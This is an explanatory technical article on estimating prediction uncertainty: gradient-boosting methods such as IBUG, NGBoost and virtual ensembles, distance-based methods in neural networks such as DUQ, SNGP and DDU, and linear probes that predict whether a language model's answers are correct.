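The method tunes either the multiplier γ (with δ = 0) or the added constant δ (with γ = 1) and keeps whichever gives better predictions on validation data. The variance of 10.67 becomes 5.33 with γ = 0.5, or 12.67 with δ = 2. Neither option changes the order of the predictions by variance, so rescaling improves calibration but not ranking. A few neighbours can have identical targets by chance, which gives a variance of zero, so the method sets a minimum equal to the smallest non-zero variance found on the validation data.

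Brophy and Lowd describe IBUG as naturally suited to aleatoric uncertainty, because it shows the range of outcomes among similar examples. Tuning k and the rescaling on held-out data also accounts for the model's own errors, but only on average. IBUG doesn't identify inputs that are unlike all the training data, because every input has k nearest neighbours and IBUG discards the affinities once it has chosen them. A bearing at 300 °C gets the same neighbours as one at the hottest temperature in the training data, as it would in a forest.

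Affinity is also a cruder measure than the RF-GAP proximities of a forest. Boosted trees are usually shallow, so their leaves hold many examples. In models trained with LightGBM, a popular boosting library, a single leaf sometimes holds more than half the dataset. Sharing such a leaf is weak evidence that two examples are similar, so affinity becomes informative only when summed over hundreds of trees.

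### Learning the variance during training

NGBoost and PGBM produce their uncertainty estimates as part of training. NGBoost boosts two quantities at once, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, with separate trees for each. It minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one training example is, up to a constant,

ln σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

If the prediction is wrong by six weeks, this loss is 3.10 for σ = 3, 2.29 for σ = 6 and 2.61 for σ = 12. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so over many examples the trees learn how large errors tend to be for each kind of input. σ therefore estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and it can be small even for an input far from the training data.

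PGBM trains a single model for accurate predictions and treats each leaf value as a random variable. It records the mean and variance of every leaf value during training, then combines them at prediction time across the leaves the input reaches. The resulting uncertainty estimate resembles the leaf variance of a forest and is probably also closer to aleatoric than to epistemic uncertainty.

### Virtual ensembles

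Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires several models that could each be right. Complete boosted models can serve this purpose, though the individual trees within them can't. Researchers still train several boosted models with different random seeds and compare them. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025), for example, uses ensembles of ten boosted models, with each tree fitted to a random half of the data.

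*Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko, 2020) describes how to get an ensemble from one boosted model. A boosted model is a sum of trees, and stopping the sum early gives a smaller model that also predicts the target. In the paper's experiments, a model with 1,000 trees supplied ten ensemble members: the sums of the first 550 trees, the first 600, and so on up to all 1,000. The authors called this a virtual ensemble and added it to CatBoost, Yandex's boosting library. It takes no longer to run than the single model, because adding up the trees already produces the partial sums.

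For regression, each ensemble member predicts a mean and a variance, much as NGBoost does. By the law of total variance, the ensemble's total variance is the variance of the members' means, which measures epistemic uncertainty, plus the average of their variances, which measures aleatoric uncertainty.

The members of a virtual ensemble are strongly correlated because they share trees. The 600-tree member contains all the trees of the 550-tree member and can differ from it only through the last 50. An error in the combined output of the first 550 trees is present in all ten members, so they can all give the same wrong answer.

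There is also the question of why partial sums should count as alternative models at all. In ordinary boosting, the difference between 550 and 1,000 trees mainly shows how much the training was still correcting. Malinin and colleagues therefore used stochastic gradient Langevin boosting, which makes two changes to the algorithm. It adds random noise to the leftover errors before each tree fits them, and it shrinks the existing model slightly at every step:

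F_m(x) = (1 − γη)·F_{m−1}(x) + η·h_m(x)

Here η is the learning rate, as before, and γ now sets the amount of shrinkage. Because of the noise, the model keeps moving among solutions that fit the data instead of settling on one, and it spends more time near those that fit better. If the noise and shrinkage are the right size, the time spent near each solution is proportional to its Bayesian posterior probability, meaning how plausible it is given the data and a prior preference for small parameters. Partial sums taken far enough apart then behave like separate draws from the posterior. This is why the virtual ensemble discards the first half of the trees and keeps only every 50th sum after that.

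The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many trees. In *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification in Gradient Boosting via Cyclical Gradient MCMC*, Tan, Huertas and Zhao argue that in practice a single run often stays close to one group of similar models and misses others that fit equally well. They therefore train in cycles. Each cycle starts by magnifying the leftover errors, which pushes the model away from its current solution, then reduces them so it can settle near a new one. The virtual ensemble takes one member from the end of each cycle. They report that this detects unfamiliar inputs much better than the original virtual ensemble.

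### Virtual and true ensembles compared

Malinin and colleagues compared a virtual ensemble with a true ensemble of ten models on eight classification and ten regression datasets. One test was whether the scores could separate ordinary test examples from rows taken from an unrelated dataset. The AUROC here is the chance that an unrelated row gets a higher uncertainty than an ordinary one. The averages over their datasets are:

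| Score | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in a true ensemble | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Disagreement in a virtual ensemble | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Uncertainty predicted by one model | 0.58 | 0.66 |

For classification, the virtual ensemble keeps most of the benefit of a true one with a tenth of the computation. For regression, it does worse than the single model's own predicted variance and only slightly better than chance. Malinin and colleagues think this is because only their classification datasets contain categorical features. Results on two artificial datasets support this. In one, the inputs were pairs of categories, and a virtual ensemble perfectly identified the combinations that never occurred in training. In the other, the inputs were positions on a plane, and it was poor at distinguishing regions without training data from boundaries between classes.

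The second test was error detection, which matters more for deciding which predictions to check. It used the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 when predictions are ranked at random and 100 when they are ranked ideally. On the classification datasets, ranking by total uncertainty gave an average ratio of 60 for a single model, a virtual ensemble and a true ensemble. Ranking by disagreement alone gave 47 for the true ensemble and 31 for the virtual one. So neither kind of ensemble detected errors better than a single model. Most errors on familiar data apparently come from noise, which a single classifier's probabilities already reflect, and the disagreement was too small to add much to the total.

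### Splitting a random forest

The same idea works much better in a random forest, whose trees don't depend on one another. Malinin and colleagues split a forest of 1,000 trees into ten parts of 100 and compared the parts' disagreement with that of ten separate forests. On the eight classification datasets, both methods had an average AUROC of 0.84 for detecting unrelated rows, and their scores never differed by more than 0.02. Training ten separate forests for this purpose therefore seems to waste computing time.

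For regression, splitting the forest into parts may be unnecessary. Once the training data are fixed, a forest's trees are independent random draws, so the variance of averages over 100 trees should be one hundredth of the variance of single trees. The disagreement between parts is then a smaller, noisier version of the spread among individual trees.

### How IBUG compares with the other methods

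Brophy and Lowd tested IBUG against NGBoost, PGBM and CatBoost's method on 21 real datasets and one artificial one. The smallest dataset covered 308 yachts and the largest 515,345 songs. They used ten-fold cross-validation and set aside a fifth of each fold's training data for tuning. Every method predicted a normal distribution and received the same variance rescaling as IBUG.

The main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a predicted cumulative distribution F with the outcome y:

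CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

Lower scores are better, and narrow distributions close to the outcome score lowest. For a prediction without any spread, the score equals the absolute error. The table counts the datasets on which IBUG was significantly better, not significantly different, or significantly worse. The last column gives the same counts for the error of the predictions, ignoring their uncertainty.

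| IBUG against | CRPS: better / same / worse | Prediction error: better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|
| NGBoost | 17 / 3 / 2 | 16 / 5 / 1 |
| PGBM | 11 / 9 / 2 | 13 / 8 / 1 |
| CatBoost's method | 9 / 5 / 8 | 6 / 16 / 0 |

The two columns look similar for NGBoost and PGBM, so much of IBUG's lead over them may come from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. NGBoost was particularly well calibrated on many datasets, though its distributions were generally too wide, and occasionally extremely so. On California house prices, its average CRPS was about 100 billion, compared with 0.21 for IBUG, although its predictions were only moderately worse.

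CatBoost's method came closer to matching IBUG. On another measure, the log-likelihood of the outcomes, it beat IBUG on six datasets and lost on five. Brophy and Lowd describe CatBoost's variance as the average of the variances predicted by the virtual ensemble's members, which is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. Their benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether the members' disagreement is useful.

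Averaging the outputs of IBUG and CatBoost's method gave the best results. The combination had a better CRPS than CatBoost's method alone on 18 datasets and a worse one on two. Compared with IBUG alone, it was better on 15 datasets and worse on one. The variance of the neighbours' targets and the variance learned in training evidently contain somewhat different information.

Rescaling mattered about as much as the choice of method. It significantly improved CRPS on 13 datasets for IBUG, 13 for PGBM, 17 for CatBoost's method and nine for NGBoost, and it never made a method significantly worse. On a building-cooling dataset, it cut IBUG's CRPS from 0.481 to 0.143. The multiplier chosen most often there was 0.1, so the neighbours' raw variance was about ten times too large. This fits the earlier point that neighbours' targets can differ in ways the model already predicts.

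After training, IBUG can also fit a distribution other than the normal to the neighbours' targets. Wine quality scores, for example, are whole numbers, which a normal distribution represents poorly. On these scores, a flexible density estimate lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.910 to 0.785.

Brophy and Lowd also tested whether the leaves found better neighbours than the inputs did. They kept the same boosted model but chose neighbours by ordinary distance, using only the features the model relied on most. Affinity gave a significantly better CRPS on ten datasets and was never significantly worse, but most improvements were a few percent or less. The model's structure therefore adds some information, but most of the signal was available from the inputs once the important features were known.

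### Tests with known uncertainty

On real data nobody knows the correct uncertainty, so benchmarks have to judge it indirectly. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the targets from random functions with known noise. They could then calculate how uncertain a prediction should be and compare this with the estimates of 17 methods. Four of these methods used boosted trees, two based on CatBoost and two on NGBoost, but IBUG and PGBM were not included.

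For all 17 methods, the epistemic estimates matched the spread of plausible functions better than they matched the expected error of the actual prediction. The expected error also includes the model's systematic mistakes, which disagreement between similar models tends to miss.

The benchmark also measured the rank correlation between each method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates. For the known values of noise and the spread of plausible functions, this correlation averaged 0.42. It was 0.52 for CatBoost-PS, which samples models from an approximate posterior, and 0.33 for NGBoost-Bag, an ensemble of NGBoost models. It was 1.00 for NGBoost-NIG, a variant that produces both estimates itself. Its two estimates ranked the inputs identically, so its epistemic estimate was useless for deciding whether a case needed more data.

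Wizgall and colleagues then trained the methods on white wines and used their estimates of epistemic uncertainty to pick out red ones. The best boosted method was CatBoost-KGB. It builds on *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference*, in which Ustimenko et al. showed that a form of boosting converges to the average prediction of a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty has an exact formula. They used this result to turn boosting into a sampler of plausible models.

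| Signal | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, wines at matched distances |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost-KGB | 0.969 | 0.572 |
| NGBoost-Bag | 0.862 | 0.519 |
| CatBoost-PS | 0.795 | 0.540 |
| NGBoost-NIG | 0.671 | 0.558 |
| Distance between inputs | 0.982 | 0.537 |

The last row is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training data while accounting for correlations between features. It needs no model, and it detected red wines better than any boosted method. In the right-hand column, the red and white wines are equally far from the training data, and the boosted methods are barely better than chance. A classifier trained on both kinds still separated them with an AUROC of 0.954, so the wines differed in ways that a model could learn.

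## Can distance from the training data, measured inside a neural network, reveal uncertainty?

In the wine test, the distance between inputs was enough to pick out red wines. Distances between raw inputs are less useful for images, because two photographs of the same cat can differ at almost every pixel. The last hidden state of a neural network seems a better place to measure distance, since training pulls the hidden states of each class together and pushes different classes apart. A network trained on cats and dogs should map cats to one cluster, dogs to another and, ideally, a bird to neither. The distance from the bird's hidden state to the nearest cluster could serve as an uncertainty score, and would take little more computation than the prediction itself.

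Distance from the training data can reveal uncertainty only if unfamiliar inputs have hidden states far from those of the training data, and if the model is wrong more often on inputs that are far away.

### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, but the hidden states of a class usually vary more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. For a hidden state z, class means μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary within a class, the squared distance to the nearest class is

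d²(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Suppose a class has two uncorrelated coordinates, with mean (0, 0) and variances of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both 4 units from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4²/4 = 4 and 4²/1 = 16, because the first point is two standard deviations away and the second is four.

Correlations between coordinates also affect the distance. If both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the squared distance is 4.4 for the point (2, 2) and 40 for (2, −2). The second point is unusual because the coordinates normally rise and fall together.

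To compute the score, a team runs the training data through the finished network once and records the means and the covariance. The same calculation works for any hidden state, including those of a language model's tokens. However, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that an early version from 2018 got competitive results only by altering the inputs slightly, combining several layers, and using examples of unfamiliar data for tuning. Such examples are often unavailable, since nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs a model will receive.

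### DUQ, SNGP and DDU

Three later methods try to make the distances more reliable. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) replaces the softmax with a centre for each class and computes how close an input is to each one:

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

Here h(x) is the last hidden state, W_c is a learned matrix for class c, e_c is the centre of that class, n is the number of coordinates in the centre, and σ controls how quickly K_c falls with distance. The network predicts the class with the highest K_c and uses that value as its confidence. With σ = 0.1, which Hofman and colleagues used, an average squared difference of 0.01 per coordinate gives a confidence of 0.61, and one of 0.04 gives 0.14. The K_c values don't have to sum to one across classes, so an image of a bird can get a low value for both cat and dog.

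Training moves each example towards the centre of its own class and away from the others, and updates each centre as a running average of its class. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that the resulting score can fail to distinguish ambiguous pictures from unfamiliar ones. A picture that could show either a cat or a dog lies between the two centres and gets a low value for both, because K_c falls so quickly with distance. Its score can therefore be similar to the bird's.

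SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) uses a Gaussian process as the output layer, which bases each prediction on training examples with nearby hidden states. The variance of the logits is small close to the training data and large far from it. When the variance is large, averaging the softmax over the logits' possible values brings the probabilities closer to an even split. For example, if the logit for "cat" is exactly 2 higher than the logit for "dog", the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. If the difference is equally likely to be 6 or −2, it still averages 2, but the averaged probability is only 0.56.

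An exact Gaussian process is too slow for large datasets, so SNGP approximates it with a fixed number of random functions of the hidden state. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, found a problem with this approximation when they trained SNGP on data with a gap in the middle. With 1,000 examples, SNGP was very uncertain in the gap. With a million, it was as certain there as where it had data, even though none of the new examples fell in the gap. Their method, DUE, instead summarises the training data with a few learned reference points, and it stayed uncertain in the gap with both datasets.

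DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the ordinary softmax. After training, it fits one Gaussian distribution to the hidden states of each class and computes the density of a new hidden state z:

q(z) = Σ_c q(c) · N(z; μ_c, Σ_c)

The weight q(c) is the share of the training data in class c. This score is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. For a single class,

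−ln N(z; μ_c, Σ_c) = ½ d_c²(z) + ½ ln |Σ_c| + constant

where d_c is the Mahalanobis distance to that class, computed with the class's own covariance.

DDU treats low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty and high softmax entropy as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty. A scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9 should have high entropy, but also high density because the network has seen many similar digits. A photograph of a shoe should have low density, and the user should then ignore its entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues keep the scores separate because the Gaussian mixture that best fits the hidden states generally doesn't give the best-calibrated class probabilities.

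### Feature collapse

All of these methods fail if the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the hidden states of familiar ones. This is called feature collapse, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent it. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs can discard any information in a picture that doesn't help with that task, including whatever would distinguish a bird from both.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network to separate two round clusters of points on a plane. The network squeezed the plane almost into a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. No distance computed from the hidden states could show that this point was far from the training data.

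They also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and tested how well the networks could distinguish its test images from photographs of house numbers. An older type of network with a Gaussian-process output had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing. A version with a constraint against feature collapse scored 0.959. The older network's failure was barely visible in its CIFAR-10 accuracy, which was 93.6%, compared with 95.7% for the constrained version. But the constrained version also had a different architecture, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement.

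### Limiting how much a network stretches distances

The usual remedy limits how much the network can shrink or stretch the distance between any two inputs:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(h(x₁), h(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

The lower limit, K_L, prevents feature collapse by keeping different inputs apart. The upper limit, K_U, ensures that a small change to the input causes only a small change in the hidden state, which helps the network generalise.

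DUQ uses a gradient penalty to encourage both. At each training example, the training algorithm computes how quickly the network's output changes with the input and penalises any departure from a fixed rate. The penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. It is also slow, because the algorithm has to differentiate a derivative. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' tests, DUQ took 3.5 times as long as an ordinary network.

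SNGP and DDU use spectral normalisation, which takes much less computation. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If a matrix scales one direction by 3 and another by 0.5, its spectral norm is 3. Dividing the matrix by 3 reduces these factors to 1 and about 0.17. Spectral normalisation therefore limits stretching but does not, on its own, limit shrinking.

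The lower limit comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most c, the whole layer multiplies them by at least 1 − c and at most 1 + c. With c = 0.5, two inputs are at least half as far apart after the layer as before it.

This guarantee is weak in a deep network. After ten such layers, the lower limit is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the upper limit is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If c is 1 or more, the argument gives no lower limit at all. Van Amersfoort and colleagues let each normalised layer stretch distances by a factor of 3, the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, and Hofman and colleagues allowed 6 for SNGP. Both values are above 1, so the argument doesn't cover these networks, although the constraint may still help in practice. Van Amersfoort and colleagues add that layers that reduce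 an image's resolution break the lower limit anyway.

A network that meets both limits might still give poor uncertainty scores, because the limits keep different inputs apart without ensuring that the distances between them are relevant to the task. For example, a function that returns its input unchanged meets both limits with K_L = K_U = 1, but the distances between its outputs only reflect differences in pixel values.

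Preserving distances can also interfere with learning. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions*, argue that it helps only if the preserved details are relevant to the classes. They tested spectral normalisation on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. It improved accuracy when they removed images at random, but clearly reduced accuracy when they made many of the classes unbalanced. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, object to the upper limit. They show that the lower this limit is, the more tightly a network's outputs must cluster around their average, which can make feature collapse worse.

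### The case for DDU

Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether several scores could detect images from three other datasets. The table gives the average AUROC over 25 runs.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
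| Entropy of five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

Using one network, DDU did about as well as the ensemble of five. It beat softmax entropy by a modest 0.02 to 0.035. On ImageNet-O, a much harder set of unfamiliar images, DDU scored 0.594 with a common residual network, compared with 0.507 for softmax entropy and 0.555 for disagreement among three networks. With VGG-16, an older network without residual connections, DDU dropped to 0.517, while the ensemble's disagreement scored 0.566. This fits the view that density works as an uncertainty measure only if the network resists feature collapse.

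They also explain why a single network's softmax entropy is unreliable for unfamiliar inputs. If an ensemble has the same total uncertainty about two inputs but its members disagree more about the less familiar one, their average entropy must be lower on that input. At least one member is therefore more confident about the less familiar input than about the other. Someone who has trained only one network can't tell whether it is like that member.

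Another experiment tested active learning, in which the model selects the examples people label next. The pool held 1,000 clear handwritten digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The network reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels when digits were selected using DDU's density, but peaked at about 50% when they were selected using softmax entropy. Selecting by entropy tended to pick ambiguous digits, from which the network learned little.

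Ignoring ambiguity helps when choosing what to label, but it is a serious drawback when predicting errors. A classifier tends to be wrong on ambiguous digits, and the density may be just as high for these digits as for clear ones.

### Postels and colleagues' test on errors

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether such scores separate right predictions from wrong ones. They trained networks on clean CIFAR images and tested them on both clean images and copies with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five levels of severity. They call this separation calibration, but the AUROC they report measures how well the scores rank wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones.

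The nine methods included softmax entropy, dropout, ensembles, DUQ, SNGP and DDU. The other three encourage hidden states to retain more information about the input. MIR trains the network so that a second network can reconstruct the input from its hidden states. DCU first trains the network to tell individual images apart, even when they have been altered. Both then use a density of the hidden states as their score, as DDU does. PostNet learns a density for each class together with the network.

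The second half of the study used street scenes, where the network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Cityscapes-C consists of corrupted photographs of city streets. For CARLA-C, the researchers trained the networks on midday scenes from a driving simulator, then tested them as the sun set and the rain grew heavier. They didn't run DCU or PostNet on street scenes, and DUQ trained successfully only on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones, averaged over five runs.

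| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.743 | – | – |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.750 | – | – |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
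| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU did much worse than softmax entropy on all four datasets, even though its classifier was slightly more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images (88.4%, compared with 88.2% for the ordinary network). On CARLA-C, DDU's AUROC was 0.467, which means that the density tended to be slightly lower for pixels the network labelled correctly than for those it got wrong.

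SNGP was the best of the six methods built around hidden states. It is also the only one of them that computes its score from predicted probabilities, which, unlike a density, reflect how close the decision was. Postels and colleagues report that SNGP consistently beat softmax entropy, but their figures show a tie on CARLA-C, the most realistic shift in the study. Hardly any method improved on the ordinary softmax there. Ensembles gained only 0.009, and dropout lost 0.011.

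The test is somewhat unfair to DDU because Postels and colleagues ranked all predictions by density alone. DDU's inventors recommend density for recognising unfamiliar inputs and softmax entropy for measuring uncertainty on familiar ones. The results are strong evidence against using density by itself to predict errors, but they don't show how well the two scores would work together.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

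A model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. Suppose it classifies 80 familiar photographs with 90% accuracy and 20 unfamiliar ones with 60% accuracy, so it makes eight errors in each group. A detector that gave all 20 unfamiliar photographs the same high uncertainty and the other 80 the same low one would have an AUROC of 1 for detecting unfamiliar photographs. Its AUROC for detecting errors would be only 0.68, because it would give low uncertainty to the eight errors on familiar photographs and high uncertainty to 12 correct predictions on unfamiliar ones.

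If the model were 90% accurate on both groups, the same perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.5 for errors. If the unfamiliar photographs were easier to classify, the AUROC would fall below 0.5. Something similar may have happened to DDU on CARLA-C. A dark sky looks very different from a midday one, but it may be easier to label than a distant pedestrian at noon. Postels and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They attribute the poor results to hidden states containing a lot of information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct.

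*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found the same trade-off in medical imaging. Scores based on hidden states were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while scores based on the network's confidence were better at predicting its errors. Rejecting inputs based on the hidden-state scores could lower accuracy on the rest.

Distances between hidden states can also fail to identify unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, and their hidden states overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

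Li and colleagues then examined four networks trained on ImageNet and found two separate causes of failure. The first was that the hidden states lacked some of the information needed to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Even a classifier trained directly on the hidden states of both, an advantage no real detector has, couldn't separate them cleanly on the harder collections. The second was that the Mahalanobis distance included irrelevant information. It uses every direction in which hidden states vary, though only a few may distinguish the unfamiliar images. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

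Finding those directions requires examples of the unfamiliar images. The directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others, so a team can't choose them in advance for every kind of image the model might encounter. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance-based methods easily detect images from a clearly different domain but do less well on images that resemble the training data. It attributes this partly to training examples with extreme hidden states, which distort the comparison.

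### Earlier layers and newer tests

Feature collapse usually gets worse towards the end of a network, so another remedy is to measure distances in an earlier layer. In 2024, Benkert and colleagues attached small classifiers to several intermediate layers and combined their outputs into an uncertainty score. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Jimenez and Katzfuss showed how to choose a suitable layer in a trained classifier and use it without retraining.

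For each layer, they compute the share of the hidden states' variance that lies within classes. They treat any layer with a share below 0.2 as collapsed, because its classes have shrunk almost to points. Among the remaining layers, they choose the one where assigning each input to the nearest class mean is most accurate. They then compress its hidden states to fewer dimensions, fit a Gaussian to each class as DDU does, and train a new linear classifier for the predictions.

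One experiment used handwritten digits as familiar inputs and pictures of clothing as unfamiliar ones. With VGG-16, which lacks the residual connections that DDU normally requires, measuring at an earlier layer raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 1.00. A residual network scored 0.99 without this change, so the test was easy.

On CIFAR-10, the method also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.023 to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. Spectral normalisation left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.022. The method's improvement probably comes from its new classifier, since the density isn't used to compute the classifier's probabilities. Jimenez and Katzfuss didn't test whether their density ranks errors on corrupted images. Their method repairs feature collapse with little computation, but the main finding of Postels and colleagues still holds.

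The 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues retested SNGP and DDU on ImageNet. The table's first column shows how accurate the remaining predictions are as the user rejects more of the uncertain ones. The other two columns give the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images.

| Method | Accuracy under rejection | Similar unfamiliar images | Very different unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
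| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

DDU's density slightly beat the ordinary network on very different images and did much worse on similar ones, consistent with Li and colleagues' findings. DDU's good score in the first column reflects its softmax entropy, which the benchmark used for rejection, rather than its density. SNGP was worse than the ordinary network in every column. This suggests that SNGP's earlier lead is less general than it seemed, though it doesn't directly contradict Postels and colleagues, who used corrupted images and a measure less affected by the network's accuracy.

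On CIFAR-10, where Mukhoti and colleagues had reported their main results, DDU did better than the ordinary network and roughly matched the ensemble. It scored 0.899 on similar images and 0.935 on very different ones, compared with 0.872 and 0.912 for the ordinary network. DUQ and SNGP both did worse than the ordinary network.

DDU's advantage was less consistent in active learning. On CIFAR-10, choosing examples by density averaged 81.4% accuracy over the course of training, compared with 79.4% for an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples. Choosing the examples with the smallest gap between an ordinary network's two highest class probabilities did just as well, at 81.5%. On an artificial dataset with five classes, choosing by density gave only 69.3%, against 87.5% for random choice. Hofman and colleagues suggest that examples near the boundary between classes are useful to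 label, and that density scores are not especially likely to select them.

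## How does a probe predict whether a language model's answer is correct?

A probe learns to tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones by training on the hidden states of both. The density scores used by DDU and similar methods instead measure how familiar an input is, without learning from examples of right and wrong predictions.

### The standard procedure

Anyone who can run the model and read its hidden states can train a probe as follows:

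1. Collect questions with known answers, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
2. Let the model answer each question.
3. Label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Comparing strings often works for short answers, while longer ones usually need a second language model as the marker.
4. Save the hidden state at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the answer.
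5. Fit a regularised logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state. Repeat this for other layers and keep the one that does best on the validation set.
6. Compute the AUROC on the test set.

The language model's weights stay frozen throughout. For a new answer with hidden state h, the probe gives the probability that the answer is right:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

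The vector w holds one weight per coordinate of the hidden state, and b is a constant. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates, (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.4, −0.3, 0.6) and b is −0.3. The weighted sum is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.1, and σ(1.1) = 0.75, so the probe gives the answer a 75% chance of being right. A sum of 0 would give 50%, and a sum of −1.1 would give 25%.

Training chooses w and b to minimise

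−(1/N) Σ_i ln p(y_i | h_i) + α‖w‖²

where N is the number of training answers and p(y_i | h_i) is the probability that the probe gives to the actual label. A prediction of 75% adds 0.29 to the sum if the answer is right and 1.39 if it is wrong. The last term is the regularisation, which penalises large weights. Probes need it because a hidden state often has 4,096 coordinates or more. With fewer examples than coordinates, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels perfectly, even ones assigned by coin flips. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula to recognise grammatical sentences, and tunes the strength of the penalty, α, on separate data.

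Choosing the layer also requires data separate from the test questions. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, tries a range of layers and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on a development set. Picking the best of 32 layers on the test questions would make the probe look better than it is.

Although p looks like a probability, it may be poorly calibrated. *Between the Layers Lies the Truth* (Badash, Belinkov and Freiman, 2026) compared linear probes with a classifier based on differences between layers. On new questions from the dataset used for training, the probes ranked errors slightly better, but their probabilities were less accurate.

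### Choosing what to predict

Researchers have trained classifiers on hidden states with several kinds of label, and the scores don't all mean the same thing.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the best prediction was two thirds. The prediction came from an extra output at the last token of the question. P(IK) isn't strictly a probe, because they fine-tuned the whole model along with this output, which could change the hidden states themselves.

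The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Its P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. The model predicted an 18% chance of correctly naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the training had included no such articles.

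A high P(IK) doesn't always indicate knowledge. A model asked for any composite number up to 100 will be right about three quarters of the time if it picks a number in that range at random.

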